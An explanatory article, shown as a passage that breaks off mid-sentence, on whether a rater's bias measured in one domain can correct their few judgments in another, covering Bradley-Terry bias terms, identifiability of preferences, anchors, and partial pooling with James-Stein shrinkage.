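# Using a person's biases measured in one domain to correct their few judgments in another

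## What it means to correct a person's few judgments for bias

When people choose between options or rate them, their answers reflect both what they value and unrelated influences, such as the order of the options or the wording of the question. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have methods for estimating and subtracting these influences. These methods need many answers from the same person, but on most subjects a person has given only a few.

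Ana, an imaginary examiner, has compared 400 pairs of history essays and five pairs of laboratory reports, picking the better one in each pair. Her history comparisons show that she favors longer essays more than their content justifies. Five pairs of lab reports are too few to tell whether she favors longer reports too. May the exam board subtract the bias it measured in history from her verdicts on the lab reports?

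Statisticians usually express a lean like Ana's in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of one choice divided by the chance of the other. With *n* comparisons in which one item is longer, the standard error of the estimate is at best about 2/√*n*, or 0.1 for 400 comparisons and 0.9 for five. A lean of 0.5 would be clear from Ana's 400 comparisons of history essays but undetectable from her five comparisons of lab reports, which is why it is attractive to use the estimate from the essays for both.

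### Preference, bias and noise

A *preference* here is what a person's judgment would express without the distortion being corrected. Whether one always exists is disputed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that economists who reconstruct the choices people would have made with better reasoning assume a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Defenders of the practice deny that they need any such agent. The exam board is asking a narrower question than the economists: what Ana would choose without one declared influence. Even that question can have no answer. If Ana has no view about two lab reports until she notices that one is longer, removing the influence of length leaves no preference to recover.

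A *bias* is a systematic influence on a person's judgments from something that someone has declared irrelevant to the preference. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) includes this declaration in its definition of bias, which is a worker's reaction to known features of a task that cannot affect the true answer, such as which item is on the left of the screen. A *bias parameter* is a number giving the direction and size of one bias in one person.

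*Noise* is variation between a person's judgments of the same thing that has no consistent direction. UNSW's *Daniel Kahneman on 'noise'* (2021) uses the example of a fingerprint analyst to show how noise differs from bias. The analyst's judgment is noisy if they see only the print and call it a match one day and inconclusive another, and biased if they change the verdict after hearing about the ballistics evidence. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare bias to a team of shooters whose shots all land off target in the same area, so that an onlooker could predict where the next one will land. Correcting a person's judgments with a bias estimated in another domain also depends on predicting the direction of their errors. Noise can't be predicted this way, so subtracting a bias doesn't reduce it.

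A person's few judgments can be very noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Someone who picks a favoured answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would show the same level of agreement (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If a person makes a particular choice 70% of the time in the long run, the share observed in only five comparisons will typically be off by about 20 percentage points, which may be more than a correction for bias would change it.

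A *domain* is a class of things a person judges. The *source domain* is the one with ample data, here history essays, and the *target domain* is the one with the few judgments to be corrected. An *anchor* is outside information that separates bias from preference, such as a known right answer. The exam board could create an anchor by padding some essays with empty sentences and measuring how often Ana prefers the padded copy to the original.

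*Reliability* is the share of variance in a measured bias that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. A researcher can estimate it by splitting each examiner's comparisons into halves, estimating the lean in each half, and checking how closely the two estimates agree across examiners. Low reliability can make a stable bias look unstable. If the lean toward length has a reliability of 0.8 in history and 0.3 in lab reports, the measured leans in the two domains would correlate at only about 0.49 (the square root of 0.8 × 0.3), even if the true lean carried over perfectly.

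### A model of choice with one bias term

The usual starting point for choices between two options is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a value *u* and makes the chance of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference in values, where logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Equal values give a chance of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Ferrara, Bonchi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-aware ranking from pairwise comparisons*, extended the model with a bias parameter for each evaluator, which raises or lowers the perceived value of every item in a given group. For one person and one irrelevant feature:

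$$P(\text{choose } A) = \text{logistic}\big(u_A - u_B + b\,(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Here *x* is 1 if an option has the feature and 0 if it does not, and *b* is the bias parameter. The bias term is zero when both options have the feature or neither does.

Suppose Ana would choose lab report A over report B 70% of the time, only A has the feature (being long), and *b* is 0.5. A 70% chance is log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.35, which the logistic function converts to a corrected probability of about 59%, so Ana still favours A, but less strongly. If *b* were larger than 0.85, the correction would reverse her verdict. If B were the long report instead, the correction would add 0.5 to the log-odds, raising the probability that she chooses A to 79%.

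The same *b* changes some judgments much more than others. A choice that Ana makes 95% of the time falls only to 92%, because a fixed change in log-odds is a small change in probability near certainty. So the correction matters most for close calls, where noise is also worst.

An additive term is one way to model a bias. Bugakova and colleagues instead model a worker who sometimes judges items by their value and otherwise reacts only to their irrelevant features. Suppose both models are set so that the longer of two equally good reports wins 62% of the time. With the additive term, a short report that is good enough will still win nearly always. In the other model, Ana ignores content in some fraction of comparisons and picks the longer report, so a short report can't win more than about 75% of the time, however good it is. Using a borrowed *b* therefore also assumes that the bias takes a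 particular form.

### The forms a bias takes

Some biases come from how a person uses the rating scale. One marker gives everything two points too many (an offset error), and another spreads the marks too widely (a scale error). Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine a lenient reviewer whose scores all lie between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who never goes above 0.4. Such differences are common. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), Japanese participants gave a mean rating of 2.69 over 36 ratings, against 1.98 for Argentine and 1.97 for Italian participants. Standardizing each rating by the person's own mean and spread removed most of the gap between countries.

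If a rating is *a* + *cu*, where *a* is the offset and *c* is a positive scale, the difference between two ratings is *c*(*u*_A − *u*_B). The offset cancels, and the scale doesn't change the order. So learning that Ana is a generous marker doesn't help the exam board work out which of two lab reports she really prefers. More generally, a correction that preserves the order of a person's ratings doesn't change which option they rank higher.

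Correcting ratings for offset and scale can also do harm. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Wang and Shah point out that real miscalibration is usually more complicated than an offset and a scale, and that a reviewer with a handful of papers gives too few scores to estimate even those two numbers.

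Ana's lean toward length is a pull toward a feature, so it still affects her choices. Such a feature can vary by degree. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting terms to the Bradley-Terry regression that ranks chatbots from the votes of a website's visitors. They divide the difference in length by the combined length, so 520 tokens (word pieces) against 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. With these terms in the model, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time. However, this regression estimates one *b* for all voters together, and a personal correction needs the individual's own *b*.

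Biases of this kind matter in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the AI model favor answers that the reward model scores highly. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) gave simulated annotators a shared bias toward woman-coded signatures. They then trained an AI model on the annotators' votes, using a variant of RLHF that skips the reward model. The AI model had used such signatures half the time before training, and it used them 96% of the time afterward.

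A third form of bias is a response to wording. The same operation can be described as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and some patients will choose it under the first description and refuse it under the second. In the model, *x* marks the option with the flattering description. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that very small differences in the wording of questions can substantially change people's answers, and that this applies to the instructions annotators receive. The same choice posed in two wordings is a ready-made anchor for measuring this bias.

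For an effect of position or order, *x* marks the slot, such as the option on the left. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that showing every pair in both orders and averaging the choices is only a partial correction. Averaging cancels the preference for one slot, but the averaged choices are still less responsive to quality than an unbiased judge's would be. Let *D* be the chance of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus the chance of choosing the second. Near equal quality, the averaged response to quality is about 1 − *D*² times what it would be without the bias. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 62% of the time has a *D* of 0.24 and loses only about 6% of its sensitivity, while one that picks the first 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8 and loses 64%. The judges in the paper's data were AI models, and one of them chose the first answer in more than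 99% of the comparisons it saw in both orders, which leaves almost no preference to recover.

A person's bias can depend on when the outcome falls. Someone may take £50 today over £60 in a month, yet prefer £60 in thirteen months to £50 in twelve. Impatience alone could be a reasonable preference, but the reversal suggests that they give extra weight to getting money immediately, and *x* then marks the immediate option. Bias can also depend on when the person judges, such as late in a session or during a bad week. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions may shift what annotators reward. They don't yet have data to support this, but their reasoning about averages is sound. Shifts that scatter around a stable preference average out as judgments accumulate, while a shift that lasts throughout data collection does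 not. If Ana judged all her history essays while exhausted, her 400 comparisons give a precise estimate of how she judges when exhausted.

### Three conditions for a useful correction

Subtracting 0.5 from Ana's log-odds on the lab reports improves her judgments only if three conditions hold, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

The first is that the exam board can identify the bias. Ana's choices alone may not reveal it, since she could make the same choices because she overrates length or because longer history essays tend to be better. The padded copies would help, because their extra length adds nothing by construction.

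The bias must also be stable across domains. Suppose Ana likes long history essays but mildly prefers short lab reports, so that her true *b* for reports is −0.2. Her undistorted chance of choosing the long report is then 74%. Her raw judgment of 70% is off by 4 points, but correcting it with the bias measured on essays gives 59%, which is off by 15. When borrowing makes a judgment less accurate like this, it is called *negative transfer*. A partially pooled estimate, which compromises between Ana's own data and the pattern across other people or domains, can reduce the error, but it requires some evidence of how stable such biases usually are.

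Research on taste gives some reason for caution. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) modelled people's ratings in ten public datasets, and in another where the same 129 people rated art, fashion and landscapes, with 184 to 247 images in each. In one large dataset of artwork ratings, 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the majority along an axis from abstract to figurative. Falling on that side turned out not to be a trait of individual raters. Taste is not bias, but a personal parameter can evidently be real in one set of judgments and still predict another poorly.

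Finally, removing the bias has to bring the judgment closer to the preference, and it is unclear whether correcting for length does this. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers compare legal documents that an AI model had written at three intended levels of quality. The better documents tended to be longer. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse document to reverse which one was longer. Assuming that extra length helps the better document as much as shortness hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document was associated with length. A correction for length could remove that whole share, but some of it might be sound judgment, because good legal work covers edge cases and details, which take space. Yang and colleagues leave open how much.

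Personality questionnaires raise the same difficulty. Some people describe themselves in whatever way sounds good, and psychologists try to remove this *social desirability* from the scores. Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, modelled it together with the habit of agreeing with any statement. The social desirability factor apparently absorbed part of Agreeableness, a trait the questionnaire was meant to measure. Yet among the 85 students who reported their university entrance grades, the corrected scores for Openness to Experience tracked those grades better than the uncorrected scores did. The correction seems to have removed real content from the Agreeableness scores and distortion from the Openness scores, and the researchers could detect the second effect only by comparing the scores with grades, a measure from outside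 the questionnaire.

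## What choices alone can reveal about a bias

Ana's 400 comparisons of history essays show how strongly she prefers long ones, but not how much of that preference is bias and how much reflects real merit in the longer essays. More comparisons would measure the overall preference more precisely, but they still wouldn't separate bias from merit.

### Any preference can explain any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a very general version of this problem. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what someone wants from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two unknowns, and an observer sees only the behavior these produce together. The *reward function* gives a number to every action in every situation, according to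 how much the person values it. The *planner* is the procedure that turns those values into actions, and it contains all of the person's biases.

The proof is that for any behavior and any reward function, however unrelated, we can define a planner that produces this behavior whatever reward function it is given. That planner and reward function together fit the behavior perfectly, so behavior can't rule out any reward function. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so collecting more data doesn't help.

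Ana's choices fit the theory that she wants nothing and picks essays by fixed habit. They also fit the theory that she wants exactly what she picks, which would make her lean toward length purely a preference, and the theory that she wants the opposite of everything she picks and fails every time. A program that acts on the wrong theory can do badly by her. A theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work implies that, whatever such a program does, some reward function compatible with Ana's behavior makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

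Simplicity doesn't help rule out silly theories here, as it usually does in science. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Given a program for the true reward function and planner, a few more lines would run it, record the resulting behavior and output the theory that Ana always behaves that way and wants nothing. That theory is therefore at most slightly more complex than the truth, and so is the theory that she wants exactly what she picks. The theory that her preferences are the exact reverse of her true ones is also about as simple as the truth, because it adds only two minus signs, one on what she wants and one on how she pursues it.

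This argument assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could design a language that gives the truth the shortest description, but they would first have to know the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the silly ones, because it has to record the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what those people would pay for goods, and the shift seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, a difference that a true account would have to include. The conjecture is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a rule that favors simplicity can't choose between a preference and its reverse if both are equally simple.

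One objection is that people work out each other's preferences every day and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behavior. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behavior.

In their example, a poker player named Alice holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand could beat her, but her opponent Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two wishes are opposites. A friend could find out which is right by watching Alice play a hand in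 which she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she still wants the same thing and acts sensibly on it.

In physics, two theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, as the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, and no evidence will ever change their relative probability. The theories about Ana are not interchangeable for the exam board, because it wants to act on her preferences as well as predict her choices.

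### What the votes of several raters determine

The board has already ruled out the strangest theories by adopting a model with one bias term. *BA-DPO*, by Ferrara and colleagues, proves exactly what remains undetermined in such a model when several raters share one value for each item and differ only in their bias parameters.

Suppose Ana and two other examiners, Ben and Chloe, compare the same long lab report with the same short one. Suppose too that the board somehow knows each examiner's chance of choosing the long report: 71% for Ana, 60% for Ben and 48% for Chloe. In log-odds these are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. Each figure is the difference in value between the reports plus that examiner's bias, and many combinations give the right totals:

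| Value of long report minus short | Ana's bias | Ben's bias | Chloe's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the top row, the long report is better and Ben is unbiased. In the bottom row, the short report is better and all three examiners overrate length. Moving from the top row to the bottom adds 0.7 to every bias and subtracts 0.7 from the value of being long. We can't tell which row is right from other pairs of reports, because making the same change for every long report leaves every probability unchanged.

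Yet Ana's bias is 0.5 above Ben's in every row, and 1.0 above Chloe's. The value of the reports is the same for all three examiners, so it cancels when the board subtracts one examiner's log-odds from another's. Ferrara and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of raters, as long as shared comparisons link them. Two raters are linked if they have both judged the same pair, and only one item in that pair has the feature. Ana and Chloe needn't have judged any pair in common if each shares one with Ben. If there are groups of raters with no links between them, the theorem applies to each group separately, and each group has its own free constant.

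Choices can't show whether a rater has a length bias if the rater has only compared long reports with long ones and short with short. When a rater has compared long reports with short ones and picked the long one every time, the estimate of their bias is infinite. This can happen by chance when there are few judgments. A rater who picks the long report 62% of the time will pick it in all of five comparisons about 9% of the time.

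Ana's 400 comparisons alone therefore contain no information about her bias. With only one rater, there are no differences between raters to estimate, and a change in the value of length can offset any change in her bias parameter. An analyst can still get an estimate of the bias by restricting the values. For example, the Chatbot Arena regression can estimate an effect of length because it gives each chatbot a single strength for all its answers, so any extra success of a chatbot's longer answers counts as an effect of style. If those answers succeed because they are better, the regression will count quality as bias.

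The theorem also depends on a restriction, namely that the raters share one set of values, much as the Dawid-Skene model assumes one true label for each item. If Ana cares more than Ben about thorough reports, the model counts her preference as bias. The votes show only that she leans toward length 0.5 more than he does, and calling that difference a bias requires a further judgment.

Bayesian software can hide the problem, because it returns an estimate whether or not the data determine one. Averaged over the three examiners, the value of length and the shared bias add up to 0.4. If an analyst assumes at the start that both follow identical, independent bell curves centered on zero, the software will estimate each at 0.2. A million more votes will not change that split, because it comes entirely from the starting assumptions.

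### Choosing where to count from

The board needs an anchor to pick a row of the table. If it knows that Ben is unbiased, the top row is right. If it decides that the average examiner is unbiased, it gets the top row again, though the examiners might all overrate length. If it decides that length should carry no value, it gets the middle row.

Ferrara and colleagues face the same choice when they train an AI model on raters' votes. They can use the model's behavior before this training as the baseline, which treats any shared lean in the votes as bias and leaves the model using the feature as often as it did before. Or they can set a target. If two answers differ only in whether they are signed Emily or Greg, a natural target is for each name to appear half the time. One of their models signed with woman-coded names 46.5% of the time before training on votes, and moving it to 50% takes a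 shift of only 0.14 in log-odds. Adjusting the bias parameters to offset this shift keeps the fit to every vote exactly the same.

The votes can't show which option is right, and Ferrara and colleagues call the choice "a normative decision". Other people can at least see a target and check whether the model meets it. But length has no natural target, since nobody thinks that exactly half of good lab reports should be long.

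The normative part is sometimes small. Hardly anyone will argue that the empty sentences in a padded copy deserve credit, and the rest can be measured. Each of the anchors below requires its own assumption.

### Known right answers

Padded copies are the simplest anchor, because the log-odds of choosing the padded copy over the original equal the bias, *b*. If Ana chooses the padded copy 62% of the time, *b* is ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49.

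Where such copies are impractical, the board can use pairs in which it knows which report is better. Suppose Ana picks the better report 80% of the time when it is the longer one and 60% of the time when it is the shorter one. If *q* is the advantage in quality, then *q* + *b* is 1.39 in log-odds and *q* − *b* is 0.41, so *b* is half the difference, or 0.49. This assumes that the advantage in quality is equally large in both sets of pairs. If the better report is more obviously better when it is long, the estimate of *b* will be too high.

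This anchor also assumes that Ana is as biased on questions with right answers as on questions of preference. She may ignore length when looking for an arithmetic error but rely on length when two reports seem equally good. Ferrara and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by having a few raters already known to be unbiased judge the disputed items. Their votes would reveal the value of the feature, from which everyone else's bias could be worked out, but someone would still have to establish that those raters are unbiased.

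### Tasks with known goals

A person's goal may be known even when no single answer is right. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used such tasks to learn a planner from examples. Their first method trains a neural network to predict what a demonstrator did from a map and the demonstrator's known goals. The researchers then freeze the network and, on new maps, adjust the guessed goals until the network's output matches the new behavior. The exam board's plan is similar, except that it carries over one number instead of a whole planner.

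Their second method doesn't need known goals, but it assumes that the demonstrator is close to rational. The network first learns to imitate a simulated, perfectly rational agent. Further training then adjusts the network and the guessed goals together to fit the real demonstrator.

The demonstrators were programs that moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged the risk of slipping, or were diverted by nearby rewards, and each type also had a noisy version. For the first method, the researchers supplied 7,000 examples with known goals and 1,000 whose goals it had to infer. They scored each method by the reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

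Averaged over all the demonstrators, the first method scored 89.5% and the second 86.4%. The same network scored 79.7% when it assumed a noisy but unbiased demonstrator and 67.0% when it assumed a perfect one, so learning the bias was better than assuming there was none. But the network was a crude planner. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, the first method scored 86.9%, while an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%. That loss was larger than most of the gains from learning a bias, and Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. The exact algorithm, though, scored only 8.7% when the rational demonstrator's choices were noisy.

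A model that predicts Ana's choices well may still be wrong about what she prefers. One version of the second method dropped the assumption of near-rationality and learned the goals and the planner together from scratch. It predicted a rational demonstrator's moves on new maps better than any other method, with 72.4% correct against 62.0% for the method with known goals. But pursuing the goals it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this can happen.

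All of this depends on the demonstrator planning the same way on every map. Shah and colleagues think that assumption is reasonable for variations of one task, but they expect people's biases to differ between tasks, because people may use rules of thumb specific to each kind of problem.

### One choice in two wordings

Economists have studied an easier way to detect a bias, which is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether people's choices change. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, imagine a company that wants to use its customers' data, where 40% of customers allow it if they have to opt in and 65% allow it if they have to opt out.

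Goldin and Reck assume that customers don't care about the default for its own sake, that which default a customer gets is unrelated to how they would choose, that a default only ever changes choices in its own favor, and that anyone who would choose the same way under both defaults really prefers that choice. Under these assumptions, 40% of customers share their data even when the default is not to share, 35% refuse even when the default is to share, and 25% go along with whatever the default is. Of the 75% who choose consistently, 53% (40 out of 75) prefer to share.

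The data don't show what the other 25% prefer, so anywhere from 40% to 65% of all customers could want to share their data. We could calculate the exact percentage if we assumed that people who follow defaults want the same things as everyone else, but that assumption may be false. Goldin and Reck applied their methods to enrollment in a workplace pension plan and found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enroll.

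The board can ask one person the question both ways, but the answers alone don't determine the person's unbiased preference. Suppose a patient's log-odds of choosing an operation are 1.2 when the doctor quotes the survival rate and 0.4 when the doctor quotes the death rate, a difference of 0.8. The midpoint, also 0.8, is the patient's preference only if the survival wording raises the log-odds exactly as much as the death wording lowers them. If mentioning death accurately reminds the patient of the danger and only the survival wording misleads, the preference is 0.4. Swapping the order of two options is easier to interpret, because each option gets the favored position once.

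Consistent answers can also be wrong. Goldin and Reck describe people who choose between a small payment now and a larger one later, with either option as the default. Someone who gives too much weight to the present may take the small payment under both defaults, and this consistency would make a biased choice look like a firm preference. Asking the same question about two future dates would expose the bias. But someone must still decide whether the person's immediate or long-term view counts, and Goldin and Reck's assumptions are compatible with either answer.

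### An assumed form of bias

If the analyst knows what form a bias takes, a person's choices can reveal it. The standard example is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away loses value by a factor of 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* is the strength of the discounting. With *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. Someone who discounts by the same percentage every day would never reverse their preference this way. If the hyperbolic form is right and choices are free of noise, the reversal alone shows that *k* is above 0.1.

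In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built this form into a program that infers preferences, beliefs and discounting together. In one of their examples, a person takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. Someone who wanted donuts from the start would have gone to a nearer branch of the shop. The program infers that the person either acts largely at random or prefers the cafe and gave in to temptation.

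In a test with three such walks, the person ended up at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the cafe, whereas a program that ignored temptation would conclude that they preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. This supports the program only modestly, because human opinion was nearly evenly divided. The person was imaginary, so the study had no true preference to check the program against.

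The program's conclusions also depend on which explanations the researchers allow. When they no longer assumed that the person knew which shops were open, both the program and the human judges rated temptation as less likely than other explanations, such as the person not knowing about the nearer donut shop or preferring the second one. Evans and colleagues conclude that a few actions often fail to single out one set of preferences. Five comparisons of lab reports would have the same problem.

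### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Most people would say the student underestimated the work. A program that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much such mistakes distort inferences about people's goals. They simulated people with several kinds of bias in small decision problems and calculated what an ideal observer would infer under various assumptions about how people choose. The usual assumption in this field is noisy rationality, where people choose better options more often but make random errors, as in the Bradley-Terry model without a bias term. When the simulated people were biased, an observer who assumed noisy rationality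 could end up further from the truth than one who ignored their behavior and kept the initial guess.

An observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better in many cases than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even an observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another did better. This is encouraging for the exam board, because a bias measured on history essays is likely to be the right type but somewhat wrong in strength.

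Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make people's goals easier to infer, if the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged into the next lane regardless of how much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers merged if they cared little about speed and tried to overtake if they cared a lot. Watching a short-sighted driver gave the observer about half of the information needed to identify the driver's goals, while watching a far-sighted one gave almost none.

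In all of these experiments, which date from 2016 to 2021, the programs inferred the goals of simulated or imaginary people. Researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modeling people's errors treats their way of choosing as fixed, and instead infers the preferences of someone who is still learning. That would matter for Ana if her marking changed during the 400 comparisons.

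*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses instructions as an anchor. A robot first watches a person demonstrate a task, then asks the person for more demonstrations, paying attention to features that the first ones left unclear. The method assumes that the person wants the same thing both times but follows the named features more closely the second time. The researchers set how much more closely by tuning on simulated feedback, so the anchor still depends on a guess about how people respond to instructions. Ferrara and colleagues have moved furthest from the early simulations, because they also estimated biases from real raters' votes.

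*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that inferred goals can carry over to a new environment without being fully identified, provided that the effects of actions differ enough among the environments already observed. But work on transferring goals generally treats the people observed as experts. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem involves an unknown bias, which observing a person in more environments doesn't reveal.

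### What transfer adds

Suppose the padded essays show that Ana's bias toward length is 0.5 in history. To subtract 0.5 from her log-odds on lab reports, the board must assume that the number means the same thing there.

The bias measured on history essays may not apply to lab reports, even if Ana's habits are unchanged. "Long" might mean 3,000 words in a history essay and 800 in a lab report. Extra length in a lab report might also come from a full description of the method, which deserves credit. The unit of measurement can change as well, because a bias in log-odds is measured relative to the noise in a person's judgments. If Ana's judgments of lab reports are twice as noisy because she knows less about them, the same underlying bias that measured 0.5 on essays would measure 0.25 on lab reports, and a correction of 0.5 would be twice as large as it should be.

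The board can use the result about shared comparisons to check part of the assumption. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have judged enough pairs in common in both subjects, their votes show whether Ana's bias toward length is still 0.5 greater than Ben's. If it isn't, the history estimate for at least one of them is wrong for lab reports. Even if it is, all three biases could have risen or fallen by the same amount between history and lab reports, and only an anchor among the lab reports would reveal that.

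## How partial pooling carries a bias estimate into a new domain

The exam board can use padded copies to measure length bias in both subjects. Suppose Ana has compared 400 history essays with padded copies of themselves, and her choices give an estimated bias toward length of 0.5 in log-odds. She has done the same with only five lab reports and picked the padded copy four times. The log-odds of four choices against one are ln 4, or 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.9. The board wants to correct her judgments of lab reports, but its estimate of her bias there is much less precise than its estimate for history essays.

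### Three ways to use other examiners' data

Leave the history essays aside for a moment. With *no pooling*, the board relies on Ana's five lab comparisons alone. It would subtract 1.39 from her log-odds, which turns a 70% preference for a long lab report into 37% and reverses her verdict on the strength of five choices. With *complete pooling*, the board assumes that every examiner has the same bias and subtracts the average, say 0.1. That estimate is stable, but it treats Ana as an average examiner. *Partial pooling* is a compromise between the two:

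$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{own estimate} + (1 - w) \times \text{average}, \qquad w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + V}$$

Here *t*² is the variance of true bias across people, and *V* is the sampling variance of the person's own estimate. The *shrinkage weight* *w* is the share of the result that comes from the person's own data.

The formula gives the weight *w* that minimizes the expected squared error, which is the sum of two parts. Sampling error in Ana's own estimate contributes *w*²*V*. The difference between her bias and the average contributes (1 − *w*)²*t*², where *t*² is the variance of that difference across examiners.

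Suppose examiners' true biases on lab reports have a standard deviation of 0.3, so *t*² is 0.09. With *n* comparisons, *V* is about 4/*n*. The expected squared errors are then:

| Padded lab reports judged | Weight on own data | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 67 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.036 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

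With five comparisons, partial pooling puts Ana's bias at 0.23, much closer to the average of 0.1 than to the 1.39 estimated from her comparisons alone, so it barely improves on complete pooling. The gain is largest in the middle row, where her comparisons and the average are about equally informative.

The board can estimate *t*² from the measured biases, which vary more than the true ones because each includes sampling error. If the measured biases have a variance of 0.15 and the average sampling variance is 0.06, the estimate of *t*² is the difference, 0.09. If the difference is negative, statisticians usually set the estimate to zero, which amounts to complete pooling.

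### James, Stein, Efron and Morris

Partial pooling rests on a surprising theorem from the 1950s. Charles Stein showed that when someone estimates three or more quantities at once, estimating each from its own data alone is not the best they can do. Some combined method has a lower total expected squared error whatever the true values are, even if the quantities have nothing to do with each other. In 1961 Stein and Willard James published a simple version. Given *p* estimates *x*₁ to *x*ₚ with the same sampling variance *V*, it multiplies each of them by

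$$1 - \frac{(p-2)\,V}{x_1^2 + \dots + x_p^2}$$

In the 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris explained why this works. If the true values scatter around zero with variance *t*², then (*p* − 2) divided by the sum of squares equals 1/(*t*² + *V*) on average. The James-Stein factor therefore estimates 1 − *V*/(*t*² + *V*), which is *w*. The more the true values differ, the larger the sum of squares tends to be, and the less the formula shrinks the estimates. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies the same weight to annotators who use a rating scale in different ways.

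The theorem concerns total error, and partial pooling makes the estimates for some individuals worse. For examiners who have each judged 67 padded lab reports, it moves each bias estimate 40% of the way to the average. If an examiner's true bias is more than about 0.49 from the average, this adds more error than the sampling error it removes. If the biases follow a bell curve, that applies to about one examiner in ten. The board would make its marking fairer overall, but its corrections would be less accurate for the examiners with the most unusual biases, and it couldn't be sure who they are.

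### From one domain to two

Ana's history essays can give a better starting point for estimating her bias in lab reports than the average examiner's bias does. Let *s* be her measured bias in history (the source domain). Across examiners, let true bias have mean *m*_S and standard deviation *t*_S in history, and mean *m*_T and standard deviation *t*_T in lab reports, with correlation *r* between the two subjects. Let *L* be the reliability of the history estimate, *t*_S²/(*t*_S² + *V*_S), which is also the shrinkage weight for history.

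The best straight-line prediction of one quantity from another has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Sampling error in the history estimate has nothing to do with Ana's bias on lab reports, so the covariance is *r t*_S*t*_T, just as it would be without the error. The error does inflate the variance of *s*, to *t*_S² + *V*_S, or *t*_S²/*L*. Dividing one by the other gives the slope, and the prediction is

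$$\text{predicted target bias} = m_T + r\,\frac{t_T}{t_S}\,L\,(s - m_S)$$

A prediction of this kind removes variance equal to the squared covariance divided by the variance of the predictor, which here is *r*²*L t*_T². What remains is

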